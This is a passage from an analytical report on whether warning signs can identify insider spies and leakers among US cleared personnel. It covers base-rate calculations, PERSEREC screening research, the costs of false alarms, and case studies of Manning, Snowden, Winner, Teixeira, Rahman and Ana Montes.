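An employer can also restrict an employee's access without firing them. The CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended something similar for Ames before his second marriage, apparently without result.

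## Can warning signs pick out a future spy among millions of cleared people?

An employer who restricts someone's access because of debt or drinking assumes that people with these problems are more likely to spy. That is true only if the problems are more common among spies than among other employees. In PERSEREC's files, roughly 33 percent of spies reportedly had debt trouble, but the files don't show how many people with clearances fell into debt and never spied.

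The 33 percent means little without the rate of the same trouble among all cleared employees. If that rate were 10 percent, spies would be about three times as likely to have the trouble as their colleagues, and debt would be a somewhat useful warning sign. If it were 33 percent, debt would be useless as a sign. If it were 50 percent, an employee in debt would be about half as likely to be a spy as one who was not in debt.

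### What caught spies can't show

A fair comparison would match each spy with similar people, such as a young sailor in debt with other young sailors. It would also use the same kinds of records for both, since a credit report will show debts that a newspaper profile leaves out. PERSEREC's espionage reports contain no such comparison figures for debt, divorce or drinking among cleared staff. National averages would be a poor substitute because officials weigh an applicant's debts and drinking before granting a clearance.

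The developers of the critical-pathway model note that personality disorders affect about one American in ten, far more people than ever attack an employer.

NOIR4USA's *How Core Psychology Also Explains Why People Do Not Become Insider Spies* suggests asking people with clearances, "Why didn't you do it?" The most useful answers would come from those who went through the same failures and crises as known spies and felt tempted. Such interviews might show what held people back, although someone who still has a clearance has good reason not to admit how close they came to spying.

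Undetected spies are also missing from the evidence. Suppose 100 people are spying and half of them drink heavily. If drinking makes spies careless, investigators might catch 40 of the 50 drinkers and only 10 of the other 50. Heavy drinkers would then make up 80 percent of the caught spies but only half of all spies. The model's developers compare this problem in their own cases to medical research that studies only hospital patients.

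Some spies have tried to avoid the mistakes of those who were caught. Ursula Wilder writes in *Psychology of Espionage* that Ames's arrest prompted his fellow CIA officer Harold Nicholson to start spying and to "do better" at escaping detection. Robert Hanssen, whose work at the FBI included studying and catching spies, believed he could outperform them. Investigators caught both men, so their cases can't show what a more successful spy looks like.

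An arrest also prompts investigators to search the person's past for trouble, but nobody does the same for colleagues who aren't under suspicion. Wilder warns that case studies make warning signs look obvious because it is easy to discount whatever hid them at the time. She adds that focusing on the spy can distract from the organization's failures. Shaw and Sellers make a similar point about the official reports that follow each betrayal. In their view, cases are rarely missed just because someone overlooked visible clues.

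### The base-rate calculation

Because spying is so rare, even a sign that spies show much more often than their colleagues may be of little use for finding them.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reported that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019 (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020). Of these, 2,949,756 had access. The rest had passed the checks but did not need access at the time.

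Nobody knows how many cleared people were spying. The calculation below assumes 40 active spies among 4 million. As a rough check, PERSEREC's public files list 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or between two and three a year. If each had spied for 10 years, about 26 would have been active at any one time. Many spied for much less than 10 years, so 40 leaves some room for people who were never caught.

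The chance that someone with a given sign is a spy can be written as:

pS ÷ (pS + q(N − S))

N is the number of cleared people, S is the number of spies among them, p is the share of spies who show the sign, and q is the share of everyone else who shows it. The top line is the number of spies who show the sign, and the bottom line is the number of all cleared people who show it.

For debt, the calculation uses PERSEREC's figure of 33 percent for spies and assumes 10 percent for everyone else. This gives about 13 spies and 400,000 other people with this warning sign. The table compares this result with others. All its percentages except the 33 percent are assumptions.

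| Sign | Share of spies | Share of others | Spies flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign needed | 100% | 100% | 40 | 4,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Debt trouble | 33% | 10% | 13 | 400,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Debt trouble, if every spy had it | 100% | 10% | 40 | 400,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A combination of signs | 50% | 0.5% | 20 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
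| The combination, then a second assessment | 40% | 0.025% | 16 | 1,000 | 1 in 64 |

The third row matters because PERSEREC's figure is probably too low. Even if every spy had debt trouble, 9,999 of every 10,000 people with debt trouble would not be spies. A sign that fewer non-spies show would help much more than one that more spies show. Anything that a large part of the workforce does, such as using an AI chatbot heavily, would be an even weaker sign.

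The combination in the fourth row is very good by the standards of this field. It is 100 times as common among spies as among their colleagues, yet it misses half the spies and wrongly flags 999 people for each spy it finds. For half of the flagged people to be spies, a combination that flagged 20 spies could flag only 20 of the other 4 million people, or one in 200,000.

Such a combination is also harder to find than it may seem. If 10 percent of employees were in debt, 10 percent were divorcing and 10 percent drank heavily, and these troubles were unrelated, one employee in 1,000 would have all three. But a divorce can lead to both debt and drinking, so more employees than that would have all three. Requiring all three would also miss every spy who had only one or two.

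The chance that a person with these warning signs is a spy stays low under other assumptions. With 400 spies instead of 40, it would rise to about one in 3,000 for debt and one in 100 for the combination. With 40 spies among only the 2.95 million people who had access, it would be about one in 22,000 for debt and one in 740 for the combination.

These figures are for people who are already spying. Preventing espionage means finding those who are about to start, and there are fewer of them. If three cleared people a year begin to spy, a check for debt would flag about one of them, along with the same 400,000 others.

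The small number of cases also makes it hard to learn which signs predict espionage. Wilder counts 12 espionage arrests in 1984 and eight in 1985, both unusually high numbers for a single year. She concludes that there are too few arrested spies to make meaningful statistical predictions about who in an organization will become one.

### Comparisons with other employees

A few researchers have compared insiders with other people, but none has shown how well warning signs identify spies. The closest is the pilot study by the critical-pathway model's developers, in which known offenders averaged much higher scores than employees with no known problems. But average scores can't show how many false alarms a cut-off would produce. If one in 200 ordinary employees scored as high as a typical offender, that would be 20,000 people in a workforce of 4 million.

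The developers also scored some individuals repeatedly and found that their scores rose as they approached the act. This pattern could help investigators tell when a case is becoming urgent. The finding would be more persuasive if researchers had also followed people who scored higher during a bad year and then recovered.

In other research, the developers found more anger, blame and feelings of victimization among people who went on to commit insider acts than among employees who were unhappy but did not. This comparison is more useful than one with contented employees, because a security office has to tell these two groups apart. But insider acts include much more than espionage, and signs that differ between the groups could still be too common to use for screening a whole workforce.

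In 2018, PERSEREC tried a different method, event history analysis, which relates people's circumstances to whether and when an event happens to them. The analysis can include people who never experience the event. The researchers combined personal facts, such as marital status and education, with local conditions, such as the property crime rate in the person's city. They judged the method workable, but they studied insider problems that may come before a major incident, so their results don't show how well it would predict espionage.

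PERSEREC's 2019 study of people who removed Defense Department resources without permission examined 392 variables across 83 cases. It found no demographic profile, but it did find common behaviors that could have allowed the department to step in. With almost five variables for every case, some patterns are likely to appear by chance. The study also did not compare these people with other employees, so it is unclear how many people behave the same way and cause no harm.

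A more practical study would compare each known spy with several colleagues of the same age, rank and job, using records made before the spy's arrest. The people scoring the records would not know which ones belonged to the spy. This would provide the missing figure for how common each sign is among similar employees. Anyone using the results to search the whole workforce would still have to do the base-rate calculation.

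### Testing every applicant

The Defense Department asked PERSEREC whether psychological tests for most or all applicants could prevent insider attacks. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts, eight of them clinical psychologists, for *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. They concluded that screening on this scale was premature.

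Baweja and colleagues call the evidence that personality and mental health matter "unequivocal", pointing to narcissism, low empathy, a tendency toward anger, and some psychiatric conditions. But they acknowledge that most of these findings come from case studies, which can't measure how strongly a trait is linked to later attacks. Traits such as introversion and narcissism are also common, so using them for prediction would produce many false positives. Nobody knows how narcissistic a person has to be to become a security concern.

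Baweja and colleagues expect the link between these traits and insider attacks to be small on average, similar in size to the link between intelligence and success at work. A link of that size can help an employer choose among 50 applicants when many of them would do well, but it is much less useful for finding a spy when only one person in 100,000 is one.

Applicants also have a strong reason to give false answers. According to research that Baweja and colleagues cite, between 24 and 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their responses to look better. Even an applicant who has no plan to spy may hide a drinking problem to get the job. Some tests include scales for detecting unreliable answers, but websites teach people how to get around such tests, and large-scale screening would probably make coaching more common.

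One alternative measure relies on a clinician's judgment instead of the applicant's own answers. It was the only one the researchers found that was designed specifically for security, and clinicians in a Department of Energy trial thought it was useful. The interview and scoring take three to three and a half hours. In fiscal 2022, the Defense Department had 437,162 people going through clearance decisions, according to a 2024 PERSEREC study. Assessing them all this way would have taken roughly 650 to 770 clinicians working full-time for a year.

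All nine experts thought the department should test more applicants, but not all of them. Baweja and colleagues recommended starting with the most sensitive jobs and using the first results to choose a smaller group for fuller assessment. The Air Force already screens recruits in similar stages, though not to find spies. Recruits fill in a questionnaire, some then see a mental health technician, and a psychologist decides who needs more help.

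The last row of the table shows why working in stages is useful. If the second assessment flags 80 percent of the spies who reach it and 5 percent of everyone else, the list shrinks from about 20,000 people to about 1,000, and the chance that someone on it is a spy rises from one in 1,000 to one in 64. But the two stages together miss 24 of the 40 spies, and the second stage helps this much only if its mistakes are largely unrelated to those of the first. If both mainly detect unhappy people, most of the 20,000 will stay on the list.

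### Using signs to guide inquiries

Supporters of warning signs can reply that these calculations test the signs on a task they were never meant for. In the preface to the 2019 evaluation, PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, calls the critical-pathway model "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy". They want the model to help investigators assess employees who have already come to their attention and decide which cases to pursue first.

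Finding a spy is much easier when investigators can start with a small group of suspects. Suppose an operation has been betrayed, and investigators know that the traitor is one of the 100 people who knew about it. Under the same assumptions as before, someone in this group with debt trouble has about a one in 31 chance of being the spy, and someone with the stronger combination of signs has about an even chance. These chances are higher only because one person in 100 in this group is a spy, instead of one in 100,000.

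An even chance that someone is a spy is still a poor basis for accusing them. It can justify checking their travel or computer records first, as long as investigators keep looking at the others. If the real spy shows few warning signs, ranking people by those signs will put the spy near the bottom of the list.

A large list could also be worth pursuing if each inquiry took little work and did no harm. Baweja and colleagues point out that preventing even one attack can matter a great deal, and the ten executions that followed Ames's betrayal support this view. But at 40 hours per inquiry, checking the 20,020 people flagged by the combination would take about 400 investigators a year, and the list would miss 20 other spies.

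PERSEREC has also promoted structured professional judgment, in which an evaluator works through research-supported factors before judging the risk and deciding how to manage it. Its 2022 reference guide calls this the current gold standard for assessing violence. The method may reduce inconsistency between evaluators, and it makes their reasoning easier to check. However, the guide is about violence, and evidence that these tools work there may not apply to espionage. Shaw and Sellers likewise recommend using specialized scales alongside their model when investigators fear a specific kind of attack.

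Evaluators could also give more weight to favorable information about a person. *Accounting for Protective Factors in Screening, Vetting, and Insider Threat Decision-Making*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government, notes that officials mostly use such information only to offset something unfavorable. It proposes also using favorable information to help sort cases. If strong family support, for example, allowed investigators to set aside half of the 20,000 false alarms without missing any spies, the chance that a flagged person is a spy would improve to one in 500. But many spies have had families, and researchers would first have to show that loyal employees have strong family support more often than spies do.

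The signs are most useful for offering help. Almost none of the 400,000 people with debt trouble in the calculation are spies, but financial counseling may do them good. In a keynote address, Lang (2018) described lists of indicators as "critical but limited" and said that the concerns they raise are likely to be ambiguous. He expected that human resources staff, rather than security or counterintelligence officers, would be the right people to handle many of the cases. A program that offers help should be judged by whether people's debts or drinking improve, since hardly any of them would have become spies without it.

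### What false alarms cost

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the employer does next. A mild example is the government's automated system for approving straightforward clearance cases, which often sends clean cases to a human reviewer by mistake. The applicant may wait longer but isn't accused of anything.

A security incident report can do more damage. In a 2018 study of suicide-related reports, PERSEREC examined 42,708 incidents from fiscal 2016 and found that 1,683 involved suicide.

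| Outcome | Suicide-related incidents | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Access suspended | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Eligibility lost for any reason | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| Clearance denied or revoked | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Time to a decision | 7.9 months | 5.4 months |

Many of these reports were probably accurate, so they aren't false alarms in the usual sense, but they show what can happen to an employee after a report. If security offices treated the 20,000 loyal employees in the calculation like the people in the other incidents, about 2,800 would have their access suspended. Together, the 20,000 would spend about 9,000 years waiting for decisions. Few would have their clearance formally denied or revoked, but months without access can hold back the career of someone whose job requires it.

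These harms may not fall equally on everyone. PERSEREC's 2024 study found weak but statistically significant links between race, ethnicity or gender and the results of security cases. An earlier study of the Navy Department found no conclusive differences. Both studies are a reason to check who gets flagged before using a scoring system widely, though neither shows that warning signs caused unfair treatment.

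Fear of being flagged can also keep people away from treatment. In survey and focus group research published in 2018, PERSEREC found that almost half of the service members who might have needed mental health support did not seek it. Those who did not seek it were more worried about the effect on their careers, but they also tended to know less about preventing suicide, so this doesn't prove that clearance rules kept them away. Baweja and colleagues warn that more screening could increase stigma and lead people to avoid care, which could make their problems worse.

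If that happened, the warning system would increase the distress it was meant to detect. It would also lose information, because a person who never sees a doctor has no treatment to report. To limit this effect, the government narrowed the mental health section of the clearance questionnaire in 2017 to matters such as certain serious diagnoses, psychiatric hospital stays and court-ordered treatment.

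In 2018, PERSEREC researchers suggested changing how service members see the career consequences of treatment rather than the rules that link the two, since many of those rules exist for safety. The low rate of revocations would help reassure people, but some of the worry is justified, because cases involving suicide-related reports took two and a half months longer to decide than others, even though they were no more likely to end in the loss of eligibility. PERSEREC recommended setting targets for handling these cases faster.

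## What signs preceded leaks to online audiences?

Herbig treats leaking to the press or the public as one of five types of espionage and describes eight leakers, including Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden.

The five leakers discussed here reached their audiences in different ways. Manning sent files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, while Snowden and Reality Winner went to journalists. Jack Teixeira posted in chat groups he belonged to. Asif Rahman passed documents to people who had no right to see them, and the documents appeared on social media the next day.

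### Chelsea Manning

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified files in 2010. Shaw and Sellers list earlier troubles, including divorce and alcoholism in her family, a forced move, bullying, failures at school and lost jobs. She had pulled a knife on her stepmother, and she had ties to hacking groups before she joined the Army.

Shaw and Sellers also list gender identity disorder, a diagnosis psychiatrists have since replaced, among her predispositions. Being transgender is not evidence that someone will leak. But the armed forces barred transgender people from serving openly at the time, and having to hide her identity may well have added to her distress.

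Chelsea Manning's conduct in the Army worried people from the start, and she was recommended for discharge during basic training. The Army later reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility for classified work, and referred her for psychiatric treatment. She also reacted violently when superiors counseled her about her performance.

People in this case had noticed her behavior and spoken up, but the Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified information.

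Shaw and Sellers don't date these events, and some happened too late for a response to prevent the leak. Manning overturned a table during a counseling session in December 2009 and sent her first files to WikiLeaks the following February. The Army demoted her after she punched another soldier in May 2010, but she had already sent most of the files. Removing her access in May would have been sensible, but the Army's best chances to prevent the leak were when it decided to deploy her and when it responded to the December outburst.

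The Army did not see the most specific signs. Manning offered her material to two news organizations and was in touch with hackers. Shaw and Sellers say these hackers knew about her discontent and her plans, and suggest that a deeper investigation might have found these conversations.

In May 2010 Chelsea Manning described her leak in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had only just met, and he reported her to the authorities. None of the soldiers who had seen her lose her temper knew as much as Lamo did. His report led to her arrest, but she had already leaked the files.

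### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents, including many about the agency's surveillance programs. The fullest official account, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), describes him as a habitual liar with a history of quarrels at work. Snowden says he acted out of concern about illegal surveillance, after raising the matter with officials.

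The committee had little direct evidence about Snowden's behavior at the NSA. Its staff did not interview him, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. They also didn't question his NSA coworkers and supervisors, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. For his earlier career at the CIA, the staff had emails and memos from the time. The table shows the main events in the committee's account.

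| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Less than three months after joining the CIA, Snowden takes complaints about pay, postings and morale to one of its ten most senior executives | His supervisors counsel him; he complains to the inspector general, then withdraws the complaint |
| October 2007 to April 2008 | His supervisor at an overseas post records repeated problems with his behavior | Six counseling sessions |
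| September 2008 | He asks to leave the post early, and travels to Washington for medical appointments after the CIA refuses | Supervisors recommend that he not return |
| April 2009 | He moves to an NSA contractor | The NSA approves him without seeing a later entry in his record |
| September 2010 | His employer, Dell, tries to place him on CIA work | The CIA refuses him access because of the entry |
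| May 2011 | Investigators complete his periodic reinvestigation | They report nothing negative |
| June 2012 | He quarrels by email with an NSA manager and copies in a senior executive | A contract manager rebukes him; he apologizes |
| July 12, 2012 | He begins downloading NSA files in bulk | The NSA's monitoring does not react |

The CIA knew much more about Snowden's troubles than his later colleagues in Hawaii did. Those colleagues described him as smart, nerdy, arrogant and "squirrelly". He often arrived in the afternoon and blamed late nights playing video games, but his supervisors considered his work adequate. Many technical staff would fit this description.

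The government had several chances to connect the two sets of information about him. On March 31, 2009, the NSA checked a database shared by the intelligence agencies, but the entry that later led the CIA to refuse him access was not added until about three weeks afterward. The public version of the review leaves out what the entry contained. The committee says it is unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about the entry.

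The reinvestigation was another chance to find the recorded problems, but the investigators didn't verify his CIA employment or speak to his CIA supervisors. They also didn't check his own account of an earlier security violation, and found no character references beyond his mother and his girlfriend. A later government review described their work as incomplete. As with Aldrich Ames, an agency had recorded problems that the people later responsible for him didn't know about.

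More direct signs appeared once Snowden began downloading files. Another administrator noticed that he was using far more storage than most employees and asked him why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fit his job. Because that job involved moving large numbers of files, the volume of data he copied did not set off any alerts. Jerry Whitworth's colleagues had likewise seen him with material he shouldn't have taken and assumed it was for work.

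Snowden also searched colleagues' personal network drives and persuaded several of them to give him their security credentials. One of these colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned. After Snowden changed jobs in 2013, his new desk lacked the equipment he needed to copy documents, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours, where he had no other reason to be.

Snowden asked for two weeks of medical leave on May 15, 2013, and flew to Hong Kong four days later. His new employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, began looking for him on June 3 and reported him to NSA security on June 5. The first newspaper article based on his documents appeared the same day.

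### Was Snowden acting on a grievance?

The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (December 2016) lists Edward Snowden's likely motivations among the subjects of the committee's two-year inquiry. The committee had published a short unclassified summary that September, the day before a feature film about Snowden opened. In The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report One Day Before Movie Release* (2016), committee chairman Devin Nunes accuses Snowden of putting Americans at risk "after perceived slights by his superiors".

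Neither The Intercept nor the committee is a neutral source on Snowden. Two of the journalists who received his documents helped found The Intercept, and committee members from both parties had asked President Obama not to pardon him.

The main evidence for a grievance is the email quarrel. Snowden had installed a software patch that crashed servers, and an NSA manager sarcastically asked who was responsible. Snowden replied to everyone on the message, copied in the deputy head of the NSA's technical services directorate, and accused the manager of "evasion and finger-pointing". According to the committee's summary, the mass downloading began two weeks after Snowden was reprimanded. But by the dates of the emails, it began 20 days after the reprimand and 17 days after Snowden apologized to the manager, who accepted the apology.

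The quarrel may have been a trigger, but the dates alone can't show this. He had been in similar disputes at the CIA six years earlier, and nobody has shown that he downloaded files after those.

Snowden had been downloading files in bulk for eight months before what he called his "breaking point", the March 2013 testimony to Congress by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. He had also contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013, so the testimony cannot explain why he first approached the press. It might have convinced him to go through with the leak.

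The evidence about his beliefs is mixed. The committee says none of his coworkers or supervisors recalled him raising concerns about the legality or morality of US intelligence work. But its review cites a coworker from an earlier posting who remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance and had no legitimate right to data on people's personal computers. A coworker in Hawaii heard him defend Manning's leak but recalled that he did not think the NSA was violating Americans' privacy. He may have changed his mind, or told different people different things.

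Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this, only that he had complained about a training test in June 2012 and asked the NSA's lawyers in April 2013 whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. Informal conversations might have left no record, but at least one of the officials would probably remember them.

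Snowden also said he feared retaliation and lacked protection as a contractor. The committee replies that he could have gone to Congress under a 1998 law that covers contractors, but acknowledges that the law does not explicitly prohibit reprisals. The committee relies partly on a Defense Department regulation for that protection. Snowden had a lawful alternative, but his doubts about it had some basis.

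The committee's portrayal of Snowden as a fabricator is partly convincing. He took the answers to an NSA employment test from the agency's network and exaggerated his résumé to get a better job. The committee overstates its case about his schooling, however. It says in its summary that he never earned a high school equivalency diploma, though a footnote cites an associate who claims to have seen official records of one from June 2004. But Snowden wrote in 2006 that he did not have even a high school diploma.

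Some evidence suggests that Snowden wanted status. In files for Greenwald, he described himself as a former CIA "field officer" and an NSA special adviser, when he had mostly done technical support. After he passed the NSA's test, the agency offered him a job at about $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000. However, the offer came after he had begun downloading documents, and a source may inflate his title so that a journalist takes him seriously. He revealed his identity four days after the first articles appeared, which brought him fame but made it much harder to return home.

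### Reality Winner

Winner's case had far fewer visible warning signs. She had served in the Air Force as a linguist before becoming an NSA contractor in Georgia in February 2017. In May she printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack people and companies involved in US elections, and mailed it to The Intercept. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to 63 months in prison.

Winner had criticized President Trump on social media, sometimes harshly. The posts were public, but they expressed lawful opinions that millions of other Americans shared, including many with clearances. Treating such posts as a warning sign would flag a large part of the workforce and punish people for their politics.

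Her father died in December 2016, about five months before the leak. PERSEREC's coders would count this as a death in the family, but it does not show that grief influenced her decision. Little evidence of trouble at work has become public. She had held the job for only about three months, so her colleagues had little time to get to know her. Prosecutors needed to prove what she did with the document and had less reason to examine how she got on with coworkers.

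The government identified Winner through computer records. After the outlet asked officials about the document, an audit showed that six people had printed it. Of the six, only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the outlet. This was strong evidence once investigators knew which document had leaked. Before then, either fact alone would have meant little, because intelligence staff print reports every day and a person may write to a news outlet for many reasons.

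### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He first typed out the contents of reports and later posted photographs of documents. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

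Some signs dated from before he enlisted. His high school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and violence, and police had refused him a firearms permit. At his sentencing, his lawyers described him as isolated and said he spent much of his time with friends online, whom he wanted to teach about world events, especially the war in Ukraine. His lawyers were seeking a shorter sentence, so they had reason to choose a sympathetic explanation, but it fits where he posted the material.

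At work, people saw Jack Teixeira looking for intelligence that his job did not require. In September 2022, supervisors told him to stop taking notes on classified material. In October, after he asked very specific questions at a briefing, they told him to stop delving into it. They also offered to train him for intelligence work, but he declined. Early in 2023, a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job. Supervisors recorded these incidents in memos, but he kept his access to classified material.

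The Air Force Inspector General published a report on the unit on December 11, 2023. Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, identifies two primary contributing factors from the report: members of the unit intentionally failed to report security concerns, and the unit had a poor culture of protecting classified information. The Inspector General found that a few people who knew most about Teixeira's searches held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. Employees in PERSEREC's focus groups had expressed the same fear 20 years earlier.

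Teixeira's supervisors knew that he was collecting information, but the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* found no evidence that anyone in his supervisory chain knew he was disclosing it. People in the chat groups could see that he was sharing it, and he told some of them that this broke the rules, in messages that prosecutors later quoted.

Besides the people who knew about his searches, the Air Force blames poor supervision of night shifts, inconsistent guidance on reporting security incidents, and a failure to pass on results from clearance investigations. Some people in the unit thought that anyone with access to a classified system had a "need to know" whatever was on it. Colleagues who believed this may have seen a technician reading about Ukraine as more of a nuisance than a danger.

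In September 2023, the Air National Guard began disciplinary and other administrative action against 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant (E-5) to colonel (O-6). The wing's commander lost his post. The group's commander received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policies and standards. Two other commanders, whom the Air Force had already suspended, lost their posts permanently. The Air Force reassigned the group's intelligence work to other organizations.

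These penalties may make other commanders take reports more seriously. The Air Force also says it has clarified who must report behavior of concern and tightened enforcement of the need-to-know rule. The tighter enforcement may help more, since colleagues can see someone reading intelligence outside his job without guessing why he wants it.

### Asif Rahman

Rahman, a CIA analyst, had worked for the agency since 2016. On October 17, 2024, he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran, took them home and photographed them. He sent the images to people not entitled to see them, and by the next day the documents were on social media, including Telegram. Agents arrested him in Cambodia that November. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and received a 37-month sentence that June.

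The criminal case revealed much about how Rahman copied and hid material, but very little about stress, grievances or anything his colleagues noticed. The Justice Department said he had been taking and sharing classified information since the spring of 2024, so someone might have detected it in the months before the October leak. After the leak, he destroyed devices and edited journal entries to conceal his opinions on US policy.

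The journal suggests that politics may have mattered to him, but a supervisor cannot see private writing. There is also no clear evidence that he wanted recognition from the people who eventually read the documents. He did not put his name to them, and investigators had to identify the source.

### An audience in place of a handler

None of the five appears to have leaked for money, but this does not clearly distinguish them from modern spies, many of whom also receive nothing. Of the 67 people in Herbig's files who began in 1990 or later, about 45 were unpaid. Only about 15 of the 67 had committed something other than classic espionage, so at least 30 or so of the unpaid offenders were classic spies.

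The figures for recognition need similar care, because people also want to impress others offline, and a handler can offer praise as well as money. Herbig records recognition as a motive for 18 of the 67 offenders. About 15 of the 67 were not classic spies, so even if all of them wanted recognition, at least about three of the 18 were classic spies.

An online audience can give a leaker admiration directly. A person with a junior job can become the best-informed member of a group, and each reply can encourage him to post more. Belonging may matter as much as admiration, because a lonely person may fear losing his place in the group if he stops sharing secrets. This explanation fits Teixeira best and Manning and Snowden only in part, and there is little evidence for it in the cases of Winner and Rahman. Nobody has measured how often such rewards lead people with clearances to leak.

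Official lists of warning signs also include secret meetings with foreign officials, unexplained wealth and suspicious travel. A leaker without a handler may show none of these, although Snowden and Rahman both went abroad around the time of their leaks. A security officer who looks mainly for those signs could easily miss someone like Teixeira.

The most useful sign at work is unusual searching for information, which also appeared in older espionage cases. Snowden searched colleagues' drives and Teixeira read intelligence unrelated to his job, much as Brian Regan searched a classified network and Jonathan Pollard requested piles of documents. The sign is the same whether the information goes to a foreign government or a chat group. But such searches often begin when the betrayal does, and people whose jobs give them wide access may not need to do anything unusual. Rahman, for example, was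 an analyst, so printing two documents would not have looked strange by itself.

Publication also changes how long a betrayal can stay hidden. Ames spied for nine years, but Rahman's last leak was public within a day, so the government could start looking for its source at once. Leaks to a small closed group fall in between. Teixeira's friends could read classified information for months, with little chance of outsiders noticing, before copies spread to larger forums and reporters found them.

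The people best placed to raise an alarm were therefore members of the group. They had signed no secrecy agreement, had no duty to report to the Air Force, and may have enjoyed what they were reading. Online contacts do sometimes come forward, as Lamo did about Manning, but Lamo was not part of a close circle of friends. Employers could try to monitor private chats, but they would have to search the conversations of huge numbers of loyal employees, many of whom belong to similar groups. Unless a member comes forward or the material spreads, an employer may have only the employee's behavior at work to go on.

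## Did spies who acted from belief show fewer signs?

A common view is that people who spy for a cause are harder to spot than people who spy because they need money or resent their employer. More precisely, the claim is that they had fewer debts, personal crises and disciplinary problems before they began. Testing it requires the same kind of information about both groups from before they began spying.

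The best-known examples are Americans who spied for Cuba. Ana Montes spied for 16 years, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers for almost 30, and Manuel Rocha for about 40. None of them seems to have done it for money.

### What the published figures compare

PERSEREC's reports do not appear to include a test of whether spies who acted from belief showed fewer signs. Herbig's table of crises and triggers groups all 209 offenders together regardless of motive. Another of her tables relates divided loyalties to citizenship and foreign preference, meaning conduct that suggests someone prefers another country to the United States. Herbig and Wiskoff compared civilians with service members, volunteers with recruits, and lone spies with those who had partners. They also traced how motives changed over time, but they list no comparison of motives with personal crises.

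The published totals can't answer the question either. Divided loyalties were a motive for 65 of the 209 offenders, and 68 offenders had trouble with debt, but the number in both groups could be anywhere from 0 to 65.

PERSEREC could probably make the comparison from its own database, but the groups would be small. Among people who began spying in 1990 or later, about 25 spied mainly for money and about 25 mainly because of divided loyalties. If, for example, eight people in the money group and four in the divided-loyalties group had been in debt, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many of these people had more than one motive, so some who spied mainly from belief may also have wanted money.

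Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the 150 spies then on record had shown at least one condition or behavior that the clearance guidelines treat as a concern. This is probably where the Defense Department training course got its figure of 80 percent. The other 20 percent, about 30 people, may not include every untroubled believer, because the guidelines also cover foreign ties. A believer with relatives abroad could be among the 80 percent without ever having been in debt or in trouble at work.

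Foreign ties may be a more relevant sign for spies who acted from belief than debt or drinking. Naturalized citizens made up 17 percent of the 150 spies, compared with 3.8 percent of the US population in 2000. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments, but only 6 percent of the others. These figures don't show that the spies acted from belief, since a foreign service can also pressure someone through their relatives. A better comparison for the 17 percent would be the share of naturalized citizens among cleared employees, nearly all of whom are loyal.

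### Ana Montes

Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba when the FBI arrested her on September 21, 2001. The most detailed public account of her case is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The inspectors examined more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed Montes and 78 current and former government employees.

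Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. A fellow student working for the Cubans offered to introduce her to friends who needed someone to translate news articles about Nicaragua. That December, over dinner in New York, she agreed to help. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and started at the Defense Intelligence Agency in September.

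She is therefore an exception to the finding that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. She was already working for Cuba when her DIA colleagues met her, so nothing they noticed could have prevented her from starting, but what they noticed might have shortened her 16 years of spying.

Montes's supervisors thought very highly of her and repeatedly gave her difficult assignments. The intelligence community chose her for a program for exceptional analysts, and George Tenet, then the second most senior US intelligence official, gave her a certificate of distinction. She lived alone in a modest condominium. The inspectors found no credible evidence that Cuba had paid her anything like the sums that Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen received from Moscow. This does not rule out smaller payments, but Montes said she would have refused any payment.

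Her record was not spotless, however. The table lists the main events that someone might have treated as a warning.

| Date | What happened | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | While at the Justice Department, she does something she later misreports; the public version of the review omits what it was | Nobody at the DIA learns the true date until 1991 |
| Before September 1985 | She opposes US policy on Nicaragua | A Justice Department official suggests that she is disloyal |
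| June 1986 | An investigator asks about her loyalty | She replies that she has a right to criticize policy, and the DIA keeps her |
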